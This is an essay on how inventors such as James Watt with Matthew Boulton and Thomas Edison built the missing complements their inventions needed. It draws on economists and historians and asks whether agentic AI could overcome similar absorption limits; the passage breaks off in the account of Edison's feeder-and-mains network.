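# Inventors who built the system their inventions lacked, and what they suggest about agentic AI

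## Why good inventions stall, and what it means to build the missing system

A sound invention can go unused for years because something it needs is missing, such as money, a precise enough machine tool or paying customers. Sometimes the missing thing turns up by itself, and sometimes the inventor or a business partner organises it. James Watt with his steam engine and Thomas Edison with his electric light are the usual examples of inventors who organised what was missing. Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* quotes Edison's biographer Matthew Josephson, who cast Edison as the Watt of the electrical age.

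If a very capable AI had ideas far ahead of its time, would they sit unused, as many early inventions did, or could the AI supply what was missing? Agentic AI has made this a practical question, because these systems pursue a goal over many steps and can act (order, pay, hire, write software) as well as answer. A chatbot with a brilliant turbine design has to wait for somebody to build the turbine, while an agent with a bank account could order it.

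### Why intelligence might not turn into power

The answer bears on a dispute about how quickly superior intelligence would change the world. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the problem to that of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. He proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), which includes the passage, praises much of his essay but says that human imperfections, institutions and law would hold things back more than Amodei expected.

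Economists have a way to make the planes and pilots exact. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which covers whatever people could do remotely. They combine the two with a standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. In its simplest form, total output Y is

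Y = (a·P^ρ + (1 − a)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the physical part and ρ sets how easily one part can stand in for the other. If ρ is below zero, the parts are complements, and adding intelligence while P stays the same pushes output towards a ceiling of a^(1/ρ)·P. Some made-up numbers show how low that ceiling can be. Let ρ be −1, give both parts equal weight, and start with one unit of each, so that output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to about 1.8. Infinite intelligence raises it to 2. Kording and Marinescu's homelier example is dinner, which takes a cook as well as a recipe, and they know of no recipe that dramatically improves the enjoyment people get from food.

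The ceiling goes away if intelligence can easily replace physical output, that is, if ρ is above zero, or if technical progress keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones. Kording and Marinescu make this point and regard it as the real disagreement between economists and AI experts. The ceiling also rises whenever P rises. Kording and Marinescu's saturation result applies when the other inputs are fixed, and they justify treating physical capacity as the slow part by noting that robots improve far more slowly than software. Someone who uses intelligence to get factories built is working to raise P. How far an AI could do that has to be found empirically, since it cannot be derived from the formula.

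The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, a more capable AI model changes little until somebody turns it into products, people learn to use them, and firms and laws adapt. They expect those steps to take decades, however fast the models improve. Their main precedent is factory electrification. Productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and then change how they hired, trained and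 supervised workers.

The two later argued more sharply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi show some of the same impatience with the opposing view, mocking writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a universal solvent for human institutions in an extract in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

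The argument has a gap, though, because a limit can lie outside a machine's design and still be within the machine's reach. An inventor who cannot get a foundry by redesigning an engine might get one with a loan, a contract and a good foreman. Narayanan and Kapoor have three replies. First, much of what organisations know is tacit, so nobody can simply download it. Second, where mistakes are serious, learning can go only as fast as safe practice allows. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. Third, they think people should keep some of these limits in place by restricting what AI systems can access. These replies give reasons why some of the missing pieces would come slowly, or only with somebody's consent, but they don't show that money and organisation cannot supply them.

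### Six terms and a dishwasher

An *invention* is a new device or method that works, like the first machine to clean plates with jets of hot water. An *innovation* is an invention in a form that people can buy and use, like the dishwasher that fits under a kitchen counter. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction in AI between new methods, such as large language models, and the applications that firms build with them.

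A *complement* is something an invention needs to be useful but does not contain. A dishwasher needs running water, electricity, detergent and eventually a plumber. The *absorption limit* is the point at which a place cannot use a new idea because complements are missing. A village that draws its water from a well, for example, could not use dishwashers. A *system builder* is a person or firm that organises the missing complements as well as the invention, such as a dealer who persuades the village council to lay pipes and trains a plumber in order to sell dishwashers.

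A *stalled discovery* is a sound idea that an absorption limit keeps out of use for years. Many unused inventions don't qualify because they work badly or cost more than what they were meant to replace, though their inventors tend to blame outside conditions. Building the missing system doesn't fix flaws in the invention itself, such as a dishwasher that breaks plates even in a house with good plumbing.

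### Teece and the assets around an invention

In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked why firms that pioneer a product so often lose the profits to imitators. In a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, he gives three parts of the answer: how well patents or secrecy protect the idea, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who controls the complementary assets. These assets are the manufacturing, marketing, servicing and other capabilities needed to make money from know-how. Teece groups them by whether the innovation depends on them and whether they depend on it.

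Generic assets need no tailoring to the innovation. Manufacturers can make running shoes with ordinary equipment, for example, apart from the moulds for the soles. With specialised assets, the dependence runs one way, while co-specialised assets and the innovation depend on each other. When Mazda brought out cars with rotary engines, it needed repair shops that could fix them, and those shops needed the cars for business. Container ships and port terminals depended on each other in the same way. Lorries were less specialised, since a haulier can convert them from container carriers to flatbeds at low cost.

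The difference decides how hard a complement is to get. A shoe factory can take on a new customer at little risk, because its machines have other uses. The owner of a rotary-engine workshop sinks money into something that loses its value if the engine fails or the manufacturer walks away. Contracts cope badly with this, and Teece concludes that an innovator who needs such assets, and whose idea is easy to copy, often does better to own them. (Scholars have several other theories of why innovators take over their suppliers and outlets.)

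Teece's main example is EMI, the British company where Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner. The scanner needed more training and servicing than hospital equipment normally did. EMI lacked those capabilities and was slow to see that they mattered, while General Electric and Technicare already had them. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973 and left the business within eight years.

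But the scanner itself never stalled, since hospitals bought it from somebody else. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, concedes that the original paper "ducked" the question of why inventions so often fail to reach the market at all, and began its analysis only at the point where a profit was in sight. The 2018 paper partly answers that question. Often an invention becomes profitable only after somebody alters an existing technology or creates a new one, as electricity needed motors that could drive machines. The people who could do that work may hold back because they doubt the invention will succeed, and it then fails because they held back. Teece adds that no market mechanism short of common ownership can guarantee the best outcome here. That is a strong claim, though a guarantee is also a high standard.

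### Hughes and the part that lags behind

In Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, the historian Thomas Hughes defined reverse salients as "missing or inadequate components that restrict the development of the whole". In an interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced the military term to a college teacher's account of the battle of Verdun, where a deep German advance had left a dangerous bulge in the French line. He preferred it to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid. A front moves forward and back unevenly along its length, and an observer can tell that one stretch lags only by comparing it with the rest. His modern example was the early Apple Macintosh, a fine computer whose software lagged behind.

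Reverse salients also appear because something else has improved, so an inventor who removes one shortage should expect to meet another. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives the example of the ship's compass. When shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and put electric motors on board, the new magnetic fields disturbed the compass. Guns were gaining range over the same years, so a small error in bearing now meant a wide miss. Elmer Sperry and several other inventors responded with the gyrocompass, which does not rely on magnetism.

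Many people tend to spot the lagging part at the same time, so spotting it rarely sets a system builder apart. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) notes how often inventors in the electrical industry independently reached the same solution at the same time. Sperry's other difficulty, finding a manufacturer, is more telling. Established firms were seldom willing to drop a product line in which they had invested heavily and take up his device, so, as Hughes writes, he repeatedly had to invent both the device and an institution to make and sell it.

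Hughes used the term "system builder" only for people who worked on a still larger scale. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his book *American Genesis*, their systems include mines, factories, corporations, banks and large workforces as well as machines. Henry Ford's included blast furnaces, railways and a sales organisation. Many of these builders had trained as engineers, managers or financiers, so the builder and the inventor need not be the same person. They shared a drive to order, centralise and control, and Hughes left open whether the results were benign.

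### Seven kinds of complement and four ways to get one

Between them, Teece's assets and Hughes's systems cover seven kinds of complement.

| Kind | What it covers | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Know-how and trained people | Staff able to run and service a CAT scanner | Teece |
| Tools and materials | Instruments, parts and inputs good enough for the job | The cheap processors and memory that AI lacked in the 1950s | Teece |
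| Production capacity | Plant that can turn the product out in quantity | The general-purpose factory that makes running shoes | Teece |
| Finance | Money to cover the years before sales | The wagon works that paid for Sperry's first arc-lighting system | Invention & Technology |
| Infrastructure | Networks that many users share | Cellular networks for mobile phones | Teece |
| Demand | Customers with a use for the product, and a way to reach them | The laser of about 1960, which had no obvious application | Teece |
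| Permission | Laws, licences and official consent | The 1977 American rule that made costly hospital equipment subject to federal approval | Teece |

An inventor who lacks one of these can wait for it, buy it, persuade its owner to provide it, or build it.

Waiting takes few resources and works when other people have their own reasons to produce the complement. AI researchers did not have to invent cheap processors, because the rest of the computer industry wanted them too. But the wait can be long, decades in that case, and once the complement arrives, everyone else can use it too.

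Buying suits generic assets. It takes cash and a willing seller, and it leaves the seller's business much as it was.

When the owner has to change something or put money at risk, the inventor has to persuade them, usually by taking on some of that risk. Apple wanted Canon's copier technology for its first laser printer, and Canon joined only after Apple had contracted to pay for a certain number of copier engines and cases. Teece warns that a partner may fail to deliver, or may learn the technology and become a competitor.

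Inventors can build a complement themselves when nobody has it or its owner won't supply it. Building is slow and expensive, and few organisations are good at everything. A personal computer draws on expertise in semiconductors, displays, disk drives, networking and keyboards, and Teece doubts that any company can keep pace in all of them. He advises ranking the complements, owning the critical ones, and taking a minority stake where cash is short. He also sees no point in building what a rival can build faster.

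The kind of complement an invention lacks limits how the inventor can get it. Knowledge is the complement an inventor can most nearly produce by thinking, so a very capable AI would have its clearest advantage there, except with tacit know-how that people never write down. A factory takes money and time, but in principle anyone with enough of both can build one. An inventor can't build permission, or honestly buy it from an official. Hughes found that small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. British voters valued their local governments, and large regional power systems did not fit them. A company in that position could lobby or wait.

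## Watt's steam engine before and after Boulton, 1765 to 1800

James Watt thought of the central idea of his steam engine in 1765. Nine years later he had a patent, debts and one trial engine that had never run properly. By 1800 he and Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, had supplied nearly 500 engines, which pumped out mines and drove mills across Britain. The principle stayed the same, so comparing the two periods gives a rough idea of how much the missing complements mattered. The comparison is rough because skilled workmen, money, better cylinders and a longer patent all arrived within about two years of each other, and Watt kept improving the engine.

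### The Newcomen engine and its wasted coal

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, had an engine pumping water by 1712. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how it worked. A boiler fed steam into an upright cylinder, whose piston hung by a chain from one end of a rocking beam. The mine's pump rods hung from the other end, and their weight pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down and lifted the rods. The engine did this ten or twelve times a minute.

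The cold jet chilled the cylinder as well as the steam, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal before it could do any work, which wasted coal. This hardly mattered at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, but it mattered a great deal in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which got their coal by sea from Wales.

Watt made scientific instruments for the University of Glasgow and encountered the problem while repairing its model of a Newcomen engine. He first tried building a wooden cylinder and using just enough cold water to condense the steam. But keeping the cylinder hot reduced the engine's power. Water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum, so some of the spray boiled in the hot cylinder, and the new steam spoiled the vacuum. A Newcomen engine could run economically or powerfully, but no adjustment of its parts would achieve both.

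Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a second vessel, the separate condenser, connected to the cylinder by a pipe. The condenser stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. An air pump kept the condenser clear. He also closed the top of the cylinder, so that steam, rather than cold air, pushed the piston down.

The closed top made the engine much harder to build. No workshop of Newcomen's day could bore a cylinder accurately enough to fit its piston, so Newcomen sealed the gap with a leather disc and a layer of water on top of the piston. In Watt's engine the water would have evaporated and carried off some of the heat he was trying to save. He therefore needed a more accurately bored cylinder, and valves and joints that did not leak.

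Newcomen's engine had spread with much less help. Local craftsmen could make nearly all of it, and they bought the cylinder and one or two other parts from an ironworks such as Coalbrookdale. In 1721 Henry Beighton published a table in the *Ladies' Diary* that gave the cylinder and pump sizes needed for a given depth and quantity of water, so even a builder who was bad at arithmetic could get them right. A syndicate held the patent rights until 1733, licensed builders and charged as much as £350 a year. After the patent lapsed, building rose from about four engines a year to eleven, with no central firm in charge. Builders still needed skill. In 1728 mine owners at Dannemora in Sweden put up an engine with an unusually large cylinder, but it broke down constantly, and they took it apart six years later.

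### Nine years without a working engine

Watt took out his patent in January 1769. John Roebuck, an industrialist, paid Watt's debts and the cost of the patent in return for two thirds of any profits. The money was not enough to live on, and Watt spent much of these years surveying canals. He also put up several Newcomen engines in Scotland. Until then he had handled only models, and the work taught him how full-sized engines behaved.

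The trial engine stood at Kinneil in Scotland. In *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, a Victorian biography sympathetic to both men, Smiles blames most of the delay on poor workmanship. Watt complained of "villainous bad workmen" who could not make a model that ran. John Smeaton, the leading engineer of the time, later saw the engine at Boulton's works and admired it, but he predicted that it would fail because nobody could find the men to make such a complicated machine in quantity. Smeaton had himself improved the rival Newcomen engine while Watt's was delayed, by testing one component at a time. In 1772 he built one with a duty, or work done in lifting water, of 9.45 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal, compared with an average of 5.59 million three years earlier.

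In a letter of 1769, Boulton turned down Watt and Roebuck's offer of a licence to make the engine in three counties. He wrote that the engine needed money, very accurate workmanship and a wide correspondence. He proposed a factory beside his own, on the canal, with trained workmen and tools too expensive to buy for a single engine. He thought this factory could make engines 20 per cent more cheaply, and improve their accuracy as much as an instrument maker's work improves on a blacksmith's. It would be profitable only if he could sell everywhere, and he wanted "to make engines for all the world".

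The plan for the missing system existed four years before anyone could act on it, because Roebuck owned most of the rights and would not part with them on terms that suited Boulton. Watt's stall was therefore partly due to the rights and the workshops having different owners, not just to a lack of skills in the country. Roebuck went bankrupt in 1773 owing money to Boulton, who took over his share. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*, Boulton paid £1,200 and £1,000 to be rid of Roebuck's creditors.

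### What changed after 1774

Boulton had the Kinneil engine shipped to Soho, the factory he had built near Birmingham in the 1760s for £9,000. His men reassembled it, and by November 1774 it was running better than it ever had. Roebuck was surprised that it ran at all, since the parts were flimsy and had stood for years in the weather. This is the best evidence that workmanship had been holding the engine back, because the machine was largely the same and the main change was who assembled it. But it was only one trial engine, and its success did not show that Soho could make dozens.

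Watt's patent had eight years left to run, and Boulton feared that it would expire before customers trusted the engine. He hesitated to pay for tools and buildings until he had more time. He already knew about imitators, because one of Watt's workmen had stolen the plans of the Kinneil engine and sold them. In January 1775 Watt went to London to ask about an extension. His advisers told him that a private Act of Parliament would cost £110, against £130 for a new patent. But mine owners fought the Bill as a monopoly, because they wanted free use of an engine that could drain their flooded mines.

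Edmund Burke, the statesman and philosopher, also spoke against it. Smiles suspected that Burke was serving mining interests near Bristol, his constituency, but according to the Hopkin Thomas Project he simply disliked monopolies. Johnson, in *The Myth of Mr Burke and Mr Watt*, questions the habit of describing the affair as a clash of two ideologies. The Russian government had offered Watt a post at about £1,000 a year, and he put off his answer until Parliament decided. The Act passed that spring and extended the patent to 1800, giving Watt 31 years of protection in all. Boulton then formally entered the partnership.

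**Cylinders.** In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a boring machine whose cutting bar ran right through the cylinder and was supported at each end, so the tool could not sag as it cut. Cylinders bored this way lost very little steam round the piston, and Wilkinson became the firm's main supplier. Historians often say his machine made Watt's engine possible. The economist F. M. Scherer, quoted by Nuvolari, is more cautious. He points out that a few engines ran without Wilkinson's cylinders, and that Watt could have gone back to Newcomen's water seal and accepted some loss of heat. Scherer concludes that the engine could have had moderate success without Wilkinson, but not as much as it had.

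Boulton's capital had to support the engine for years. Smiles reports that in 1782, seven years after the Act, the engine had still not made a profit, and on some Saturdays the partners borrowed from friends to pay the workmen's wages.

**Drawings and erectors.** Boulton and Watt mostly sold a design and their supervision of its construction. *The Development of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari and Verbong, 2001) describes their usual arrangement in Cornwall. The partners provided the drawings, oversaw the building work and supplied a few critical parts, such as some of the valves, at cost. The mine bought everything else and built the engine house. The firm also printed short technical booklets so that distant mines could deal with minor faults themselves. Written instructions could not easily replace supervision, however. When Watt returned to Cornwall in June 1781, he found that his men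 had been neglecting their work and drinking, and he took some time to put things right.

*Boulton and Watt* in Grace's Guide lists the suppliers of the engine parts. Besides Wilkinson's cylinders, the engines used piston rods from James Spedding of Whitehaven, tubes from Izons of West Bromwich, and heating cases from the Eagle Foundry and William Whitmore in Birmingham. By the 1790s Thomas Horton had nearly all the trade in boilers. Customers got heavy pieces such as flywheels near home. The partners didn't open Soho Foundry, a purpose-built engine works, until 1796, 27 years after Boulton's letter proposed one and four years before the patent ran out.

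For most of the patent's life the partners were far from vertically integrated. They organised other people's workshops and left customers to pay for the parts. They ran short of cash so often that this was probably the only way they could have grown, and it depended on ironmasters who could do the work. The new engine also threatened rival engineers in Cornwall. At the Chacewater mine Watt met Jonathan Hornblower, a local builder of Newcomen engines, and Minor Victorian Writers' *Boulton and Watt (IV.)* explains that Hornblower's trade would have ended if the new engine succeeded. Doubters in the district bought a second-hand boiler and put up another Newcomen engine instead.

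### A third of the coal saved

Boulton and Watt took their profit as a yearly fee, equal to one third of the money a customer saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. If W is the work done in foot-pounds, p the price of a bushel of coal, and d the duty of each engine, then

fee = (p·W / 3) · (1/d_Newcomen − 1/d_Watt)

By Nuvolari's figures, the Newcomen engines that Smeaton surveyed in Cornwall in 1779 had an average duty of 7.1 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal. Watt's pumping engine began at about 18 million and reached 26 million once he had settled the design. The table is for a mine with 710 million foot-pounds of pumping to do, which is about 118,000 gallons raised 600 feet. It counts everything in bushels of coal, so the price of coal doesn't affect the comparison.

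| Engine | Coal burnt | Coal saved | Fee | Coal plus fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 7.1 million | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| Early Watt, 18 million | 39.4 | 60.6 | 20.2 | 59.6 |
| Later Watt, 26 million | 27.3 | 72.7 | 24.2 | 51.5 |

With the later engine, the mine's combined cost for fuel and the fee fell by almost half. The fee arrangement also eased customers' doubts, since a mine that saved no coal owed nothing. It gave the partners a reason to send good erectors, because a badly built engine earned them less. But the payments came in slowly, which probably made it harder for the firm to pay its Saturday wages.

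The formula's weak point was that it relied on a hypothetical Newcomen engine, so somebody had to estimate how much coal that engine would have burnt. If the partners had used Smeaton's best engine of 1772 as the standard, instead of the Cornish average, the fee in the example would have fallen by about a third, from 24.2 bushels to 15.9. Customers often objected to the calculations, and in some cases the partners agreed to a fixed yearly payment instead.

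Mine owners had other grievances. Pumping was heaviest in winter, so the largest fees fell due when the mines produced least. Owners learned the amount only at the end of the month, when they had to pay it. From the early 1780s, large-scale mining on Anglesey pushed down the price of copper, so a fee that had seemed generous began to seem oppressive.

A fee based on coal savings was worth most where coal was expensive, and there were few such places. "There is no other Cornwall to be found", Boulton wrote to Watt, and urged him to make an engine that could turn machinery. James Pickard had patented the crank in 1780, so Watt devised a set of gears, the "sun and planet", to avoid the patent. He also made steam push the piston in both directions, which gave smoother motion and roughly doubled the power of a cylinder of a given size.

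Mill owners needed to know what size of engine to buy. Watt fixed the horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, and rules of thumb soon followed, such as one horsepower for every 100 cotton spindles. The firm also fitted out the Albion Mills in London as a showpiece. The mill lost money, but it persuaded brewers and some northern textile manufacturers to order engines. By 1800 the partners had built 496 engines by one count, and 62 per cent of them turned machinery. (Other historians put the total at 479 or 449.)

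### How far and how fast the engines spread

Nuvolari, Bart Verspagen and Nick von Tunzelmann used a list of every known steam engine built in eighteenth-century Britain. For 1775 to 1800 it includes 479 Boulton and Watt engines and 616 Newcomen engines, though the Newcomen figure includes some of an older type by Thomas Savery. The old engine outsold the new one even when Watt's design was at its best and had a national firm behind it. The old engine was cheaper to build, and the coal it wasted still didn't matter much to buyers on a coalfield.

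Watt's engines were spread more evenly across the country than Newcomen engines. Moran's I measures how much neighbouring counties resemble each other. It is near zero if engines are scattered at random and rises if they cluster. For Newcomen engines in this period it was 0.192, which is very unlikely to be chance. For Watt engines it was 0.074, which could not be distinguished from a random scatter.

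They also fitted a standard S-shaped curve to each county's engines. If P is the share of eventual adopters who already have an engine at time t, the curve is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·t

and the time from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of the final total is about 4.4 divided by b. The average b was 0.07 for Newcomen engines and 0.26 for Watt engines, or roughly 63 years against 17. The gap also appears within single counties.

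| County | Newcomen engines, years from 10% to 90% | Watt engines, years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwall | 58 | 15 |
| Shropshire | 78 | 15 |
| Lancashire | 76 | 22 |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 80 | 24 |
| Northumberland | 73 | 30 |

I would be wrong to read these figures as the speed of Boulton's organisation alone.

Watt's engine arrived in a country that had sixty years of experience with steam, including people who could run an engine and owners who knew what it was for. Some of the fitted curves depend on guesses about the future. The best fit for Lancashire implies that its 74 Watt engines were only a twentieth of the eventual total.

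Fuel economy explains part of the pattern of adoption. Von Tunzelmann calculated that a new Watt pumping engine paid for itself where coal cost more than 5 shillings and 10 pence a ton, and that replacing a working Newcomen engine with one made sense only above 11 shillings and 3 pence. The share of Watt engines in each county rises with the price of coal, but in many counties the price fell between those two thresholds, where it doesn't settle the choice alone. Boulton's selling probably explains some of the rest. Newcomen engines came from local builders who served their own districts, while Boulton and Watt sought customers across the country from the start. Nuvolari concedes that his statistical model leaves out what suppliers did, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

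### What the monopoly cost

Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that Watt's patent did more harm than good. They estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while his patents were in force, and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years afterwards. They say Boulton and Watt used the courts to hold back better engines, above all Hornblower's two-cylinder engine and the high-pressure engines that came after 1800. Their earlier work estimated that the patent delayed the industrial revolution by up to two decades.

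The horsepower comparison is weaker than it looks. The first figure averages the forty years from 1760, so it includes nine years before Watt had a patent. The second comes from a straight line drawn between estimates for 1800 and 1830, so it can't show whether growth picked up when the patent lapsed or ten years later.

Boldrin and Levine call Hornblower's engine significantly more efficient than Watt's. Nuvolari finds the two about equal, because the gain from using steam in one cylinder and then again in another needs much higher pressure than Hornblower had. In trials in 1791, one of his engines achieved duties of 14.8 and 27.2 million. But the partners did obstruct him. They helped defeat his request to Parliament to extend his patent, and after winning test cases against other builders, they made the owners of his engines pay royalties.

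George Selgin and John Turner have answered Boldrin and Levine three times. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), they say that the claim of a two-decade delay rests on a distorted record, and in *Watt, Again?* they find many of the same faults in the later version. Their fullest reply, *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), concerns high-pressure engines. They agree that these engines developed only after 1800, but they blame causes other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that the engines were too dangerous. They add that the patent may have sped up their development, because the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick revived high-pressure steam to invent around it.

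Much of this depends on how broad the patent was. Boulton and his friend William Small had advised Watt to describe principles of action instead of a particular machine. Joseph Bramah, a rival engineer, complained that Watt had patented "not for what he had invented, but for what he might invent in future". During the lawsuits Watt claimed six features, among them the closed cylinder and the use of steam to push the piston, and hardly anyone could improve on Newcomen's engine without using at least one of them. Selgin and Turner, as summarized in Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), answer that the law of the time did not allow a patent on a general idea, so Watt's covered only the condenser. On that reading, Trevithick's engine, which released its steam into the air, would have been lawful all along.

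The courts upheld the patent in 1799, but the partners had chosen to sue builders who were plainly copying them. The first they sued, Edward Bull, had made a simplified Watt engine. The rulings are therefore little evidence of whether the patent covered an engine with no condenser. Even so, the risk of a lawsuit from Boulton might have deterred an inventor with no money, whatever the exact law was.

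In *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, Bottomley (2021) uses new archive material to argue that Boulton and Watt went to court reluctantly and were ultimately willing to license the condenser. Scherer, quoted by Boldrin and Levine, says the partners' refusal to license clearly slowed improvement. Both could be right if the partners became willing only after the disputes had already slowed improvement.

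The length of the patent is easier to judge. The original patent would have expired in January 1783, and Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that the firm had broken even by that year. They take this as a sign that it did not need protection lasting until 1800. Without the extension, though, the partners would have lost their monopoly about when they recovered their costs, so Boulton had good reason to hesitate in 1775. A shorter extension might have satisfied him, and seventeen more years of royalties look hard to justify as a return on his investment.

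Events in Cornwall after 1800 don't fully support either side. The mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt, and the firm called its agent there, William Murdock, back to Birmingham. Elsewhere the firm kept up its prices and its orders grew, so customers evidently paid for more than the legal right to a condenser. But the Cornish mines did not make rapid progress once they were free of the patent. The owners saved on fees and neglected their engines. In 1811 the three pumping engines at the Dolcoath mine had duties of about 13, 8 and 8 million, hardly better than Smeaton's old average for Newcomen engines.

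In that year a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the design, running and duty of each engine. Engineers and their employers could now see which designs worked best. Trevithick put up a high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine in 1812 and left others free to copy it. By the 1820s Dolcoath's three engines had reached a duty of roughly 45, 35 and 30 million, and the mine's yearly coal bill had fallen from about £11,200 in 1811 to £4,600 in 1823, although coal was slightly cheaper by then. Cornwall's average duty rose from 28 million in 1821 to more than 50 million by the early 1840s, and the best engines passed 100 million.

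Most of these gains came from Watt's design running on high-pressure steam. In the mid-1820s, a mine owner tested it against the rival two-cylinder type by ordering one of each. The single-cylinder engine reached 42 million and the two-cylinder engine 40 million. The two-cylinder engine also cost more to build, so Cornwall settled on the single-cylinder design. This result counts against the claim that Watt's patent had held back a clearly better machine, Hornblower's two-cylinder engine.

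The patent affected how Cornish engineers worked. Nuvolari and Verbong count 873 British patents for steam engines between 1750 and 1852, of which fewer than 2 per cent went to Cornwall, although it had the country's liveliest community of steam engineers. Nuvolari and Verbong attribute this to the county's experience of Boulton and Watt. Although the results were in print and people throughout Britain discussed the high-pressure engine's fuel savings straight away, the engine did not spread widely outside Cornwall for years (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009, *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*).

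## Edison's electric lighting system, 1878 to 1892

Boulton and Watt's customers could buy most of an engine from existing ironworks. In the 1870s, most of what an electric lamp needed was not for sale, including meters, underground cables and efficient dynamos (machines that turn motion into electric current). Lamps were less scarce. Inventors had been making materials glow with electricity for about eighty years, according to Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023), and the British chemist Joseph Swan had tried a carbon filament in an airless glass bulb about fifteen years before Edison's carbon lamp of 1879.

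Swan had no network to power a lamp, but his early lamps also burnt out too quickly to be useful, and a perfect supply would not have fixed that. Edison's and Swan's lamps both later reached the market, and their British companies merged in October 1883. The Thomas A. Edison Papers, an editing project at Rutgers University, also list a firm that Edison's French company formed to sell Swan lamps in Europe.

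### Working back from the price of gas

In September 1878 Edison visited a Connecticut workshop that made arc lamps, which give light from a continuous spark between two rods. Arc lamps suited streets and large halls but were far too bright for a sitting room. A week later the *New York Sun* published his plan to light lower Manhattan from fifteen or twenty dynamos, through underground wires, with a meter for each customer. He had no lamp that lasted, and most of the other parts did not yet exist.

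Edison modeled his system on the gas industry. *Forty Years of Edison Service* (Martin, 1922), a history written by a friend of his for the New York Edison Company, describes him buying up back volumes of the gas journals and studying how New York used its gas jets. Street lighting, the part of the trade that arc lamps threatened, took only about a tenth of the gas companies' output in London. Edison wanted the rest of the trade, and wrote in a notebook that his object was an "exact imitation of all done by gas".

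In *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (2024), the historian George Wise writes that Edison first worked out what electric light had to cost to compete with gas, and then what each part had to be like to meet that cost. This led him to a lamp of about 100 volts, 1 ampere and 100 ohms.

The resistance of the lamp mattered because copper was expensive. A lamp's power P, its current I and its resistance R are related by

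P = I²·R

so a 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm draws 10 amperes, and one with a resistance of 100 ohms draws 1 ampere. The wire that feeds the lamp has a resistance of its own, r, and wastes I²·r as heat. With a tenth of the current, r can be a hundred times higher for the same waste. A wire with a hundred times the resistance has a hundredth of the cross-section, so it needs about a hundredth of the copper. In general,

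copper needed = k·L²·P / (R·W)

where L is the length of the wire, W is the power the engineer is willing to waste in it, and k depends on the metal. Doubling the lamp's resistance halves the copper. Doubling the distance quadruples it, which later set a limit on how far Edison's stations could reach.

Edison chose 110 volts as a compromise. A higher voltage would have saved more copper, but he had trouble making filaments that stayed stable at high voltages.

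Edison needed high-resistance lamps mainly because he connected them in parallel, so that a customer could turn off one without affecting the others, as with a gas jet. Arc lamps usually ran in series, so the same current passed through all of them and one break put them all out. In parallel, each lamp draws its own current, and the mains must carry the total. A thousand 1-ohm lamps drawing 10 amperes each would need 10,000 amperes. Charles Batchelor, Edison's closest assistant, wrote in November 1878 that a rival's low-resistance lamps would need "enormous large conductors".

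Edison may not have reasoned quite as directly from gas prices to lamp resistance as Wise's account implies. His first idea was a regulator that briefly cut the current to each lamp before its filament could melt. The lamps had to be wired in parallel, because in series each interruption would have put out the rest. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System* dates his preference for high resistance in parallel circuits to November 1877 but does not settle when he realized that it was also the cheapest arrangement. His laboratory certainly understood the saving a year later, before he had a working lamp.

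### Feeders, mains and a third wire

Even with high-resistance lamps, the obvious layout used far too much copper. A thick cable left the station and branched out, with lamps attached all the way along. Voltage falls along a cable, so the lamps near the station burned brighter than those at the far end unless the cable and its branches were very thick.

Edison split the network into feeders and mains. The feeders ran from the station to several points in the district and had no lamps on them. The mains ran along the streets between those points and supplied the buildings. A large voltage drop along a feeder was acceptable because attendants could raise the voltage at the station to compensate. The voltage dropped very little along the short mains.

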